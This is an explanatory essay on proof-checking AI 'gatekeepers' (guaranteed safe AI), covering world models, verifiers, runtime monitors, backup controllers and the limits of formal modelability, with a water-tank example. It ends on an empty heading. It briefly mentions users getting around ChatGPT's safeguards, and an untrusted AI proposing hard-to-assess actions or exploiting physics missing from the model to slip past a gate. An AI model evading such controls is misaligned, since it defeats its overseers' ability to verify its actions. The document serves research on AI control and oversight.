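# Formal modelability as a limit on the scope of AI gatekeepers

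## What an AI gatekeeper is and why it needs a model

An AI gatekeeper is a system that sits between another AI system and the world and lets an action through only if a mathematical proof shows that the action is acceptable. That other AI system may be a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. The designers do not need to trust it, because a small piece of ordinary software checks the proof for every action. Researchers have proposed gatekeepers for power grids, medical devices and aircraft, where mistakes can do serious harm, and for future AI systems so capable that their makers could not rely on them to behave safely.

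The usual alternative is for developers to test an AI system by putting questions to it, or by hiring skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving, and to release it if little goes wrong. Testing can reveal faults, but it cannot rule them out in cases the testers did not try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and that users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper calls for something closer to what engineers provide for a nuclear plant, which is an estimate of how likely the system is to do harm, supported by an argument.

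The proposal comes largely from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes under the name "davidad". In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), he suggested separating the part of an AI system that learns how the world works from the parts that plan and act. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page credits the idea to him and to Eric Drexler, among others. Dalrymple then took it to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, where *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) laid out a programme to build a working gatekeeper. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding; its director and plans have since changed.

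### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and his co-authors call the wider family of designs "guaranteed safe AI" and build it from three parts.

A *world model* is a mathematical description of a domain that specifies what may happen after a given action. It is a function $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$, where $S$ is the set of possible states of the domain, $A$ is the set of actions and $O$ is the set of things the AI system can observe. For each state and action, the function returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The model only needs to describe enough of the world to express the harm in question.

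A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of harm. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of an AI policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The *verifier* checks a proof that an action or controller meets the specification, relative to the world model. In the formal definition, it computes or estimates the specification's number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. The check can happen once for a whole controller before installation, or at every action while the controller runs.

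A verifier can check some properties by examining only the AI system. For example, "a tiny change to a photograph never changes the label" concerns only inputs and outputs. But physical safety also depends on the world outside the system, as Dalrymple points out: the command "open valve 3" can be harmless or disastrous depending on what is behind the valve, and neither the command nor the network that issued it determines which. Proving anything about harm therefore requires an explicit model of how commands lead to consequences.

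The proof serves as a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check, however hard it was to find. Anyone who claims that 8,633 is not a prime number can provide the factors 89 and 97, and a sceptic can check the claim with one multiplication. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one, so people need to understand the checker but not how the proof was found. A powerful and untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one.

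People cannot ignore the model, because a certificate shows only that the action meets the specification if the domain behaves as the model describes. Checking the proof more carefully does not test whether the domain behaves that way. This is why Dalrymple calls the model the "root of trust" and wants teams of people to audit it, in a language that domain experts can read. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics that any method for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model merely makes them explicit. That seems right, and it helps a regulator who wants to dispute an assumption. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof that rests on it may lead people to trust it more than they should.

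The specification carries a similar risk. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) states that a certificate proves that an action satisfies the encoded rule, but not that the rule captures safety, law or ethics.

### A water tank with an AI controller

A small invented example makes the parts concrete. A tank with straight walls supplies some houses. An AI controller decides when to open the inlet valve, and a gatekeeper allows this only if the water provably stays below the rim for the next ten minutes. After ten minutes the valve closes unless the controller has obtained a new permission. The world model consists of these figures, together with the rule that water in minus water out equals the change in volume:

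| Quantity | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Height of the rim | 3.00 m |
| Floor area | 2 m², so 20 litres raise the level by 1 cm |
| Inflow with the valve open | 90 to 110 litres a minute |
| Water the houses draw | 0 to 40 litres a minute |
| Error of the level sensor | at most 2 cm either way |

Suppose the sensor reads 2.40 m, so the true level is at most 2.42 m. With full inflow and nobody drawing water, the level rises by 110/20 = 5.5 cm a minute, or 55 cm in ten minutes, to at most 2.97 m. The gatekeeper therefore lets the valve open. At a reading of 2.45 m, the level could reach 3.02 m, so the gatekeeper blocks the action.

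One possible certificate for the first case uses the function $B(t) = h(t) + 0.055\,(10 - t)$, where $h(t)$ is the level in metres after $t$ minutes. The level cannot rise faster than 0.055 m a minute, so $B$ never increases. $B$ also starts at 2.97 or less, and $h(t)$ is never greater than $B(t)$ during the ten minutes, so the level stays at or below 2.97 m. The checker has to confirm only these three short facts and does not need to simulate the tank. Control engineers use the term barrier certificate for a function that separates where a system starts from where it must not go, and Dalrymple lists barrier certificates among the forms of proof that a gatekeeper should accept.

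This result is cautious. On an ordinary day the houses draw perhaps 30 litres a minute, the inflow is about 100, and water that starts at 2.45 m ends near 2.80 m. The gatekeeper blocked a harmless action because its model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it covers everything that can happen and may also cover things that can't. Too much caution of this kind can make the system useless. If the engineers knew so little about the pump that they had to allow for 1,000 litres a minute, the worst-case rise would be 5 m and the valve would never open.

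The example also shows how a specification can omit an important requirement. A controller that never opens the valve satisfies "stay below the rim" but leaves the houses without water.

### Soundness and completeness

A gatekeeper is *sound* if it lets through nothing that violates the specification, and *complete* if it lets through everything that meets it. Both terms are relative to the model. The tank's arithmetic is sound and complete because it permits exactly the openings that are safe under the model. A verifier that rounded 5.5 cm a minute up to 6 would still be sound, but it would block the valve at 2.40 m, because the sum would come to 3.02 m, even though the model allows the opening. Rounding down to 5 would make it unsound, because it would pass a reading of 2.46 m, from which the level could reach 3.03 m under the model.

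A gate that never opens is sound, because it never approves an unsafe action. But when the actions are computer programs with no limit on how long they run, no gate can in general approve every safe action and no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves this in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* for rules as simple as "never perform the forbidden operation". One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have not proved the conjecture in nearly three centuries. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a closely related theorem about guardrails for AI agents.

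These results limit gatekeepers less than their titles suggest. They rule out a gate that admits every safe program and no unsafe ones, but a gate can still keep out all unsafe programs if it also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle gives the working example of the kernel verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small extension programs inside an operating system's core. The verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe. If programs have a time limit, a checker can in principle run each one to the limit and judge it, though in the worst case a checker that is never wrong must spend nearly the whole limit doing so. Hard cases are also rare among programs not written to be hard. In Pérez-Acle's simulation of 2.2 million random programs, a test that ran each for at least 128 steps caught every unsafe one.

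Unlike a random program, an AI system trying to get past the gate may deliberately propose actions that are hard to assess. The gate guards against this by placing the burden of proof on the AI, which must propose actions it can certify. Engineers call a gate *fail-closed* if it blocks whatever it cannot assess and *fail-open* if it lets such things through. A proposal it cannot assess makes a fail-closed gate somewhat less useful, but not less safe.

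### Uncertainty with odds and without

The model of the tank gives the houses' draw as a range, 0 to 40 litres a minute, without probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, meaning that one can list what might happen but has no basis for saying how likely each possibility is. Under *probabilistic uncertainty*, the possibilities have probabilities. For example, the pump's records might show that it surges above 110 litres a minute in one ten-minute run out of ten thousand.

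The verifier has to treat these differently. Suppose the specification changes to "the probability of overflow in any ten-minute run is at most one in a thousand". The verifier can count every pump surge as an overflow and still get a probability of one in ten thousand, well within the limit. It has no odds for the houses, so the bound must hold whatever the houses do. This is why the formal definition has the model return a set of distributions, called a *credal set*. The proof must cover every distribution in the set, so it takes the worst case over the unknown part and calculates the odds for the rest.

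Replacing the range of household use with an average makes the proof unreliable. If the houses draw 20 litres a minute on average, the worst-case rise falls to 45 cm, and a reading of 2.50 m passes because the calculated maximum is 2.97 m. But on a holiday weekend when everybody is away and the pump runs at full flow, the water rises towards 3.05 m. The proof contains no error, but it relies on odds for household use that nobody knew.

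A guarantee can also account for doubt about the model as a whole. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one-minute steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee is 99.0% over ten minutes but about 24% over a day of 1,440 steps. The tank may do far better than this lower bound, but the guarantee weakens quickly over long periods. The value of $\epsilon$ has to come from experience or judgement because no proof establishes it.

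### The runtime monitor and the backup controller

Splitting the day into ten-minute permissions does not improve the 24% by itself, but it helps if a *runtime monitor* checks between permissions whether the model still fits. A runtime monitor is a program that compares incoming observations with what the model allows.

The model allows the tank's water level to rise by a net 2.5 to 5.5 cm a minute while the valve is open. If the first reading is 2.40 m, the reading three minutes later should be between about 2.43 and 2.61 m, allowing for sensor error in both readings. Suppose it is 2.66 m. No combination of pump flow and household water use in the model produces that reading. Perhaps a builder has connected a second supply pipe that nobody added to the model. Whatever the cause, the proof no longer covers the situation. If the water keeps rising this fast, it will reach the rim within five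 minutes, but the permission lasts for another seven.

Now a *backup controller* takes over. This is a simpler controller with its own proof, which rests on weaker assumptions. The tank's backup shuts the inlet and opens a drain that carries 300 litres a minute, and its proof assumes only that all the pipes together bring in less than that. The backup wastes water, but this kind of trade-off is normal. Dalrymple describes a backup policy that gives up performance for guarantees that hold in a wider variety of situations.

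Switching everything off is not always an option. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a self-driving car at speed needs a backup that can steer it to a safe stop. That backup needs a world model too, though a cruder one. The monitor detects only departures that show up in something it measures, and it must do so early enough for the backup to act. A burst main that filled the last half metre in ten seconds would be too fast for both the monitor and the backup.

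### How far the need for a model reaches

The tank is an easy case because its physics fits in one line and engineers can measure every range in the table. Other candidates are harder. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch applications that include translating computer code, household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, and they concede that people may not be able to write an accurate enough model by hand for systems as complex as human users or the world economy. A domain's *formal modelability* is the degree to which it can be given a world model that is sound, checkable by people and precise enough to be useful. It appears to determine where gatekeepers can be used, which would include tanks and power grids but not friendship or politics.

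The tank's engineers can also make the valve open more often by fitting the pipe with a regulator that caps the inflow at 100 litres a minute. The worst-case rise then drops to 50 cm, so the gatekeeper now lets the valve open at a reading of 2.45 m, which it used to block. The tighter model is true because the engineers changed the system, not because they learned more about it. This is good engineering for a water pipe, but it might not be for a school or a labour market. Does the need for a model then settle how widely gatekeepers can be used?

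## What makes a domain formally modelable

Most domains fall somewhere between those that a formal model fits and those that it does not, so the need for a model does not by itself determine how widely people can use gatekeepers. A water tank is easy to model and a school is hard, but they differ in several ways, and many domains resemble the tank in some of these ways and the school in others. It therefore helps to split formal modelability into separate conditions.

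In 2024, Dalrymple described the domains that ARIA wanted for an early demonstration. A suitable domain should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree, at least informally, on how it works and that people can measure it in enough detail. The remaining difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts" or, less preferably, that the calculations are slow. The domain should also be "predictable in principle", so that small initial differences do not overwhelm its later behaviour. An electricity grid roughly fits both descriptions, since it has many parts but engineers understand them and can measure what they do.

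Dalrymple also asked for data free of systemic bias, or a plan for dealing with it. A footnote warns that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and that in areas such as crime dynamics both the parameters and the structure can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose a city models burglary from arrest records. If the police patrol one district twice as heavily as the others, they will probably make more arrests there, and the district will look more criminal. Every figure in the model may be accurate, but using arrests to measure burglaries is an error, and auditors who read only the model may miss it.

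The rest of the list concerns whether a demonstration would be worthwhile. Dalrymple wanted domains with large benefits, a need for high trust and an existing controller to compare against. He also wanted problems that come in many sizes, from almost trivial to beyond today's methods. A domain that doesn't meet every criterion may still be modelable, because he wrote the list to choose early trials.

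### Six conditions

ARIA's criteria yield three conditions. *Settled understanding* means that people who know the domain agree on what can follow from what, for example that water in minus water out equals the change in volume. *Adequate observation* means that instruments or records show the state of the domain closely enough, and that they measure the thing the specification is about. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. *No swamping by initial conditions* means that small errors in measuring the starting state do not grow enough to make the answer useless while the guarantee runs.

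A domain in which an AI acts among people must meet three more conditions. *Human conduct in aggregate* means that the model can treat people in bulk or as a range of behavior, without predicting what a particular person will do. The tank's model, for example, needs only the total draw of the houses. *Stability under use* means that the regularities in the model still hold once the gatekeeper starts acting on them. Water meets this condition, but road traffic may not, since drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. *Writable harm* means that the harm can be stated as a formula over things the model describes. "Water above 3.00 m" is easy to write as a formula, but "the pupil lost heart" is not, and any test score used in its place will miss cases.

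All six come in degrees, and they depend on the question as well as the domain. A forecaster can put useful bounds on tomorrow's temperature but not on the hour when rain will reach a particular street three months from now.

A domain that fails one of these conditions can still have a sound model. A model in which anything may happen next is sound for every domain, and anyone can check it, but it supports no useful guarantee. Engineers can account for what they do not know by widening the model's ranges, as with the tank's pump, but if the ranges become too wide, the gatekeeper blocks nearly everything and the model is no longer useful. Wider ranges do not help with a harm that nobody can write down, or with a bad measure that nobody has noticed.

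### Five test cases

The scores below are judgements, and each one concerns a particular question about the domain.

| Condition | Turbulence: path of one eddy | Mortality table: deaths in a large group | Chess: avoiding defeat | Auction with fixed rules: price charged | Open conversation: no harm to the listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled understanding | yes | partly | yes | yes | no |
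| Adequate observation | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| No swamping by initial conditions | no | yes | yes | yes | doubtful |
| Human conduct in aggregate | yes (no people) | yes | yes (any legal move) | yes (any bid) | no |
| Stability under use | yes | mostly | yes | yes | no |
| Writable harm | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Turbulence is the irregular swirling of a fluid, such as the air behind a wing. Physicists have had equations for ordinary fluids since the nineteenth century, but turbulence is still hard to predict in detail because small measurement errors grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in an eddy's measured position doubles every second. An error of 1 mm grows to about 1 m in ten seconds, because $2^{10} = 1024$. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the prediction by only about ten seconds. Engineers can often get a usable answer,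 with a margin, for the average load on the wing, which depends much less on individual eddies.

A mortality table gives the proportion of people of each age who die within a year. If an insurer covers 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance of dying this year, it expects 100 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$, and the probability of more than 150 deaths is well below one in a hundred thousand. The insurer can rely on this bound without knowing who will die or why. An epidemic breaks the assumption of independence, so a sound model has to let the death rate itself vary, which loosens the bound. The score for stability is only "mostly" because people who know they are ill have more reason to buy a policy.

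The rules of chess are a complete model of the game. Both players see the whole board, and the model can allow the opponent any legal move, so it needs no theory of how opponents think. The difficulty is computation. There are far more possible games than atoms in the observable universe, and a gatekeeper that had to prove that a move does not lose would block most openings despite its perfect model. Programmers have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, so the same gatekeeper would judge every move correctly in those positions.

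In one kind of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum price, whichever is greater. With bids of £120 and £100 and a minimum of £80, the winner pays £100. The winner never pays more than they bid, because the winning bid must be at least as high as both the second-highest bid and the minimum. This proof holds for any bids. But if the specification is that the seller gets a fair price, the proof fails, because bidders can secretly agree to keep their bids low without breaking any of these rules. A model would then have to describe the bidders as well, and the auction would no longer meet several of the criteria for formal modelability.

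Conversation does badly on almost every row. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) wrote that phone companies can model the connections and lines, and even the statistics of use, but he thought it impossible to model what people say to each other. Part of the reason, according to Worden (2026) in *AI and World Models*, is that people rely on a *common ground* in conversation, the overlap between what each believes about the physical, social and mental worlds. The same remark can comfort one listener and hurt another, and a transcript does not record why. A gatekeeper could still prove narrow facts about a chatbot's messages, for instance that none contains a string from a fixed list, because those facts do not depend on the listener.

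### Physical, predictable, computable

Social domains can score higher than physical ones. Chess and auctions are human inventions, and they do better than the eddy because people fixed their rules and enforce them. Smith borrowed the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas whose objects, properties and relationships people have defined clearly in advance. His examples were bacterial infection of the blood, warehouse inventories and the flight paths of planes approaching an airport. He contrasted them with negotiating a conflict and with teaching. Warehouses and flight paths are human arrangements, so his division also places social domains on both sides. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which is mainly about the physical world, extends its framework to social domains only where they are "bounded and operationally defined". That restriction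 seems right, and it would include the auction.

Physical domains are not always formally modelable either. In a column that egdaylight quotes on a computing blog, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson states that complete discrete mathematical models "do not exist of complex physical systems". Physical tasks also tend to involve people. Worden argues that a guardrail that considers only physical consequences would cover very little of what people want AI to do, because harm can also be social. For example, a household robot may carry a tray safely but wake a patient who needs to sleep.

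Modelability also differs from predictability. Nobody can predict the next spin of a fair roulette wheel, but a model that gives each pocket an equal chance supports exact bounds on a casino's losses. Conversely, a woman may predict her brother's reactions very well without any model that a stranger could check, and a neural network may forecast accurately for reasons nobody can interpret.

A domain can be formally modelable even if some questions about it are not computable. A computer program is about as modelable as anything can be, because the definition of its language fixes what each step does. Even so, no checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever perform a forbidden operation. A computer could solve chess in principle, but the search takes too long. Better algorithms or faster machines may help with chess, but they would do little for a conversation whose harms nobody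 can define.

### Laws inside shielded arrangements

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (1999) argues in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*, that a law of nature, in the sense of a dependable regularity, holds only where a suitable arrangement produces it. She calls such an arrangement a *nomological machine*, from the Greek word for law. It is a "fixed (enough) arrangement of components, or factors, with stable (enough) capacities", and it produces regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. A capacity is what a thing can contribute to an outcome, such as the capacity of one mass to attract another.

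Cartwright's main example is the orbit of Mars, which Johannes Kepler found to be an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a pull between sun and planet of $GmM/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant, $m$ and $M$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. But the ellipse follows only if no other massive body disturbs the pair, a requirement she calls *shielding*. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its calculated path, the cause was Neptune, a planet missing from the description. Similarly, when a builder connected a second supply pipe to the tank, the law about water was still true, but the model no longer described the arrangement.

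The parts also need to be arranged correctly. Cartwright remarks that resistors and capacitors thrown into a paper bag will not conduct a current, although each has the capacities textbooks describe.

She treats economics in the same way. In the simplest case, with a single good, a tax on the good raises its price. Cartwright also considers a model from the economist Harold Hotelling in which two goods interact in both production and consumption. A tax $t$ on the first good changes its price by $tA/D$, where $D$ is positive and $A$ depends on how supply and demand for the two goods respond to each other. If $A$ is negative, the tax lowers the price. So "taxes raise prices" is reliable inside some economic arrangements and false in others, much as whether planets move in ellipses depends on what else is nearby. Cartwright sees a difference in how the two fields test their claims. Physicists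 have managed to build clear samples of their arrangements, while economists usually have to test indirectly, with much less clear results.

Her account suggests why the auction did well in the table. Its rules fix the parts and their order, and they shut out whatever the bidders may be thinking, just as a laboratory shuts out draughts and stray magnetic fields. In *Introduction*, a short summary of the book, Cartwright notes that engineers who build a microchip screen out every influence they cannot model in their theory. Healy (2006), in *More Cartwright*, quotes a reading on which, where nature does not repeat itself, a law applies only if people control and shield the setting, in both the natural and social sciences. If so, modelability is partly something people build, as when the regulator on the tank's pipe made a tighter model true.

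Cartwright goes further and claims that the world itself is "dappled", with pockets of order and large areas where there may be no laws. She argues that our evidence, the patchy success of actual science, gives no reason to expect that a finished theory would cover everything. Whether she is right hardly matters for gatekeepers, because even if a complete theory exists, engineers do not have it, and a verifier can use only a model that somebody has written down.

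### How strong a model can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of making world models on a scale from 0 to 5, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | What the developers rely on |
|---|---|
| 0 | No world model; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made |
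| 3 | One or more probabilistic cause-and-effect models, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | No world model; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A *sound abstraction* is a simplified description of a system that leaves out detail but still allows everything the system could do. If the tank's engineers describe the water level in 10 cm bands, the abstraction is sound if it allows every change between bands that the real water could make. ARIA planned to work at Levels 2 to 4.

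The scale ranks methods, but the conditions limit how high a domain can reach on it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that developers can use different levels within one system, perhaps with Level 5 for sensors, but that nobody will reach Level 5 for social phenomena. That is too sweeping for social arrangements with fixed rules. For example, the proof about the auction price comes close to Level 5 because it has to model only the software that applies the rules.

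For open social situations their remark seems right. Language models can now write formal models of such situations with little effort, and by the paper's estimate this method could reach Level 2 or 3, possibly 4, depending on the audit. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of auditing such models. Two language models were given the same description of a hospitality robot setting out seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh, and they produced different maps of the possible states and the moves between them. Both maps might be sound, since they can omit different details, but auditors have no settled science of seating guests to judge them by.

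Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too chaotic and complex to model adequately. They point out that a guarantee can allow for uncertainty about the model. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios for losing control of AI involve systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems can exist, sufficiently accurate world models can too. This argument has a gap, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the world may do in response. An AI may also plan reliably using knowledge held in a neural network that nobody can audit.

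### The gap between model and world

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth. Smith opens with this incident and concludes that a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented it.

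Smith calls what such a proof establishes "relative consistency", because it relates two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, to each other and not to the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models but, he argues, none of how models relate to the world. A warning system whose model omits the moon can pass every proof. A proof at Level 4 has the same limit. It relates a simplified model to the equations of physics, but someone still has to measure which objects are present for the equations to describe.

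Smith's everyday examples illustrate the problem as well as the missiles do. Some traffic lights detect cars by their metal, so they miss bicycles, and he once saw the lights change while a slow tractor was halfway across the junction. Specifications have similar gaps. A buyer might order a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, uses at most 200 watts and holds half a cubic metre. A flimsy plastic bag that kept cool would meet the order, and so would a refrigerator that threw things at whoever opened it. Conversely, a good refrigerator would fail the temperature test if a customer ran a toaster inside it. People fill such gaps in contracts with common sense, which a verifier lacks.

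Smith acknowledges that his argument applies to every use of models, including human thought, so it is not a special objection to gatekeepers. He also grants that attempts at proof often reveal errors. But a proof can't replace a record of working in the real setting, which is why people accept most programs. A simulation can't replace it either, since its designers build it from the same model. Smith was writing about missile defences, which nobody could test in a real war. The tank's engineers, however, can fill it with someone standing at the tap, compare the readings with their table and correct the figures. Two domains might meet all six conditions equally well and still deserve different amounts of trust, because in one of them people can find the model's mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

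## The argument that gatekeepers stay narrow by themselves

One might expect engineers to put gatekeepers on water tanks and leave schools alone. The *natural-limit claim* turns this expectation into a forecast: gatekeepers will stay confined to some domains because people cannot model the others formally. If that is right, a society that does not want gatekeepers in its schools and courts needs no rule to keep them out. The argument has four premises:

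1. A gatekeeper can certify only what its world model covers.
2. People can build adequate world models for some domains only.
3. Most of social and economic life lies outside those domains.
4. Nobody will install a gatekeeper where the model is inadequate.

Few people dispute that a gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe can certify only what its model covers. But the model can be smaller if the gatekeeper guarantees less.

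Whether road traffic lies inside the natural limit depends on which safety promise people want. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on LessWrong, discusses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for keeping distance, giving way and braking. The post first said that if all cars obey the rules, they "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". After a reader objected that roads can be slippery and that pedestrians do not follow RSS, the author changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents", which is a much weaker promise. If a pedestrian jumps out from behind a parked van, the car may still hit them without contradicting the proof, because the car was not at fault.

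### Where Ammann draws the line

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, described the method's scope in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (January 2025). She wrote that it best suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Her examples are electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and she thinks there are more such domains than people expect. The method is less suited to problems where the outcome depends on what individual people do and their actions do not average out over large numbers. She also doubts that it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

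Supply chains involve buyers, drivers and strikes, so the line she draws does not simply separate machines from people. She says where the method works well, but she does not predict that nobody will use gatekeepers beyond that line. Her claim therefore supports the premise about adequate models but not the premise about what people will install.

Ammann limits the kind of AI as well as the kind of domain. She considers systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but could not discover new physical principles by computation alone. The upper limit makes sense, because an AI that knew physics missing from the model might do harm through effects the proof doesn't cover.

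One commenter complained that supporters call the method suited to "well-understood closed domains" when discussing whether it is feasible, but appeal to the need for guarantees about AI in general when arguing that it is important. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work it could cover. Ammann's post doesn't estimate this, so the premise that most of social and economic life lies outside the method's scope remains a plausible guess. She does explain that narrow uses could matter because gatekeepers that secured power and water supplies would reduce the damage a hostile person or AI could do.

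### Impossible, too costly or unwise

Critics who say that people "can't" model a domain may mean that no amount of work would produce an adequate model. They may mean that the work would cost more than the guarantee is worth. Or they may mean that a gatekeeper would be unwise even if people could build and afford it, perhaps because they would trust the proof too much. Impossibility would limit gatekeepers permanently, but a limit set by cost could disappear if costs fall. If a gatekeeper would only be unwise, people might install one anyway.

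*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a proof about an AI's behaviour in the real world is "probably not possible even in principle", because people might be wrong about how the world works. They can be wrong about computers too. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but programs can sometimes flip bits in a cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours, an effect called rowhammer. The objection is sound against anyone who claims certainty. But, like Smith's point about models, it applies equally to tanks, computers and schools, so it cannot explain why gatekeepers would be confined to some domains.

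Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, has an argument that does separate domains. In a comment on the post about cars, he wrote, "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes an open world as one that contains unknown failure modes and new categories of things and behaviour. A careful controller needs a measure of its own uncertainty. Engineers can measure this uncertainty for things like those in the training data. For something new, the system must first represent it as different from those things, and Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that it will. For example, a car's software might classify a new kind of electric scooter as a pedestrian and predict that it will move at walking pace.

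Ammann replies that a gatekeeper does not need a complete definition of safety. It can use a list of states that the system must not enter and rely on a backup controller. In the *black-box simplex architecture*, the verifier proves only that, over the next couple of steps, the system stays where the backup can still rescue it, not that the advanced controller will be safe all day.

In the tank example, ten-minute permissions allowed the valve to open at readings of up to 2.42 m. If the monitor instead checks every minute, and the backup drain can lower the water whenever it opens, the proof has to cover only two minutes. The water rises by at most 11 cm in that time, so the valve may open at readings of up to 2.86 m.

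This answers the complaint that guarantees over short periods are useless. It does not fully answer Dietterich, because the backup also has a model, and something new can break its assumptions. He and Ammann agree about much of the open world, since she gives up on guarantees for chatbots. They differ more over how far engineers can treat a road or a grid as closed. The car post's author accepted Dietterich's general point and his suggestion to call such results "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety as long as the listed assumptions hold. Dietterich treats safety as continual redesign in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025). A proof about the machine does not cover budget cuts and staff turnover, which he said in his comment are often the biggest threat to a safe system.

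### The cost of a model

Andrew Dickson mostly argues that the models are out of reach for now. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he predicts that strong guarantees will not arrive in the near term for most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern. He doubts that they will arrive soon even for purely physical systems. Engineers used formal tools to show that the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

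Biology looks harder still. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need measurements to start from. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain at that rate would need about a billion terabytes. A chatbot's makers would not know whose mind to model, because they cannot know whether someone will post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger.

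Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, reaches a similar conclusion. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and likes formal verification as one method among several. But he thinks a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. He estimates that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He would rather people spent the time studying the threats directly, by asking what could go wrong and why.

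Ammann mainly replies that critics demand precision where a sound bound, like the one on the tank's level, is enough. Such a bound does not need complete data about the starting state. She also gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat human players. But Ammann concedes that the approximation has no certified error bound, so the example shows that a crude model can support good performance, not that it can support a guarantee.

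She also expects AI to make modelling easier, by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases that its human writers missed. Dickson agrees that AI will help with proofs, but he expects major help with modelling and specification only from a superintelligence, which would be too late. So far there is much better evidence that AI can help with proofs than with modelling. Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 paper, reported in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems' success rate at proving that given programs meet their specifications had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. When the AI had to write the program as well, success ranged from 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language. These large gains are only weak evidence that AI could soon help people model a hospital, because programs are among the easiest things to model.

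### A model of nearly everything

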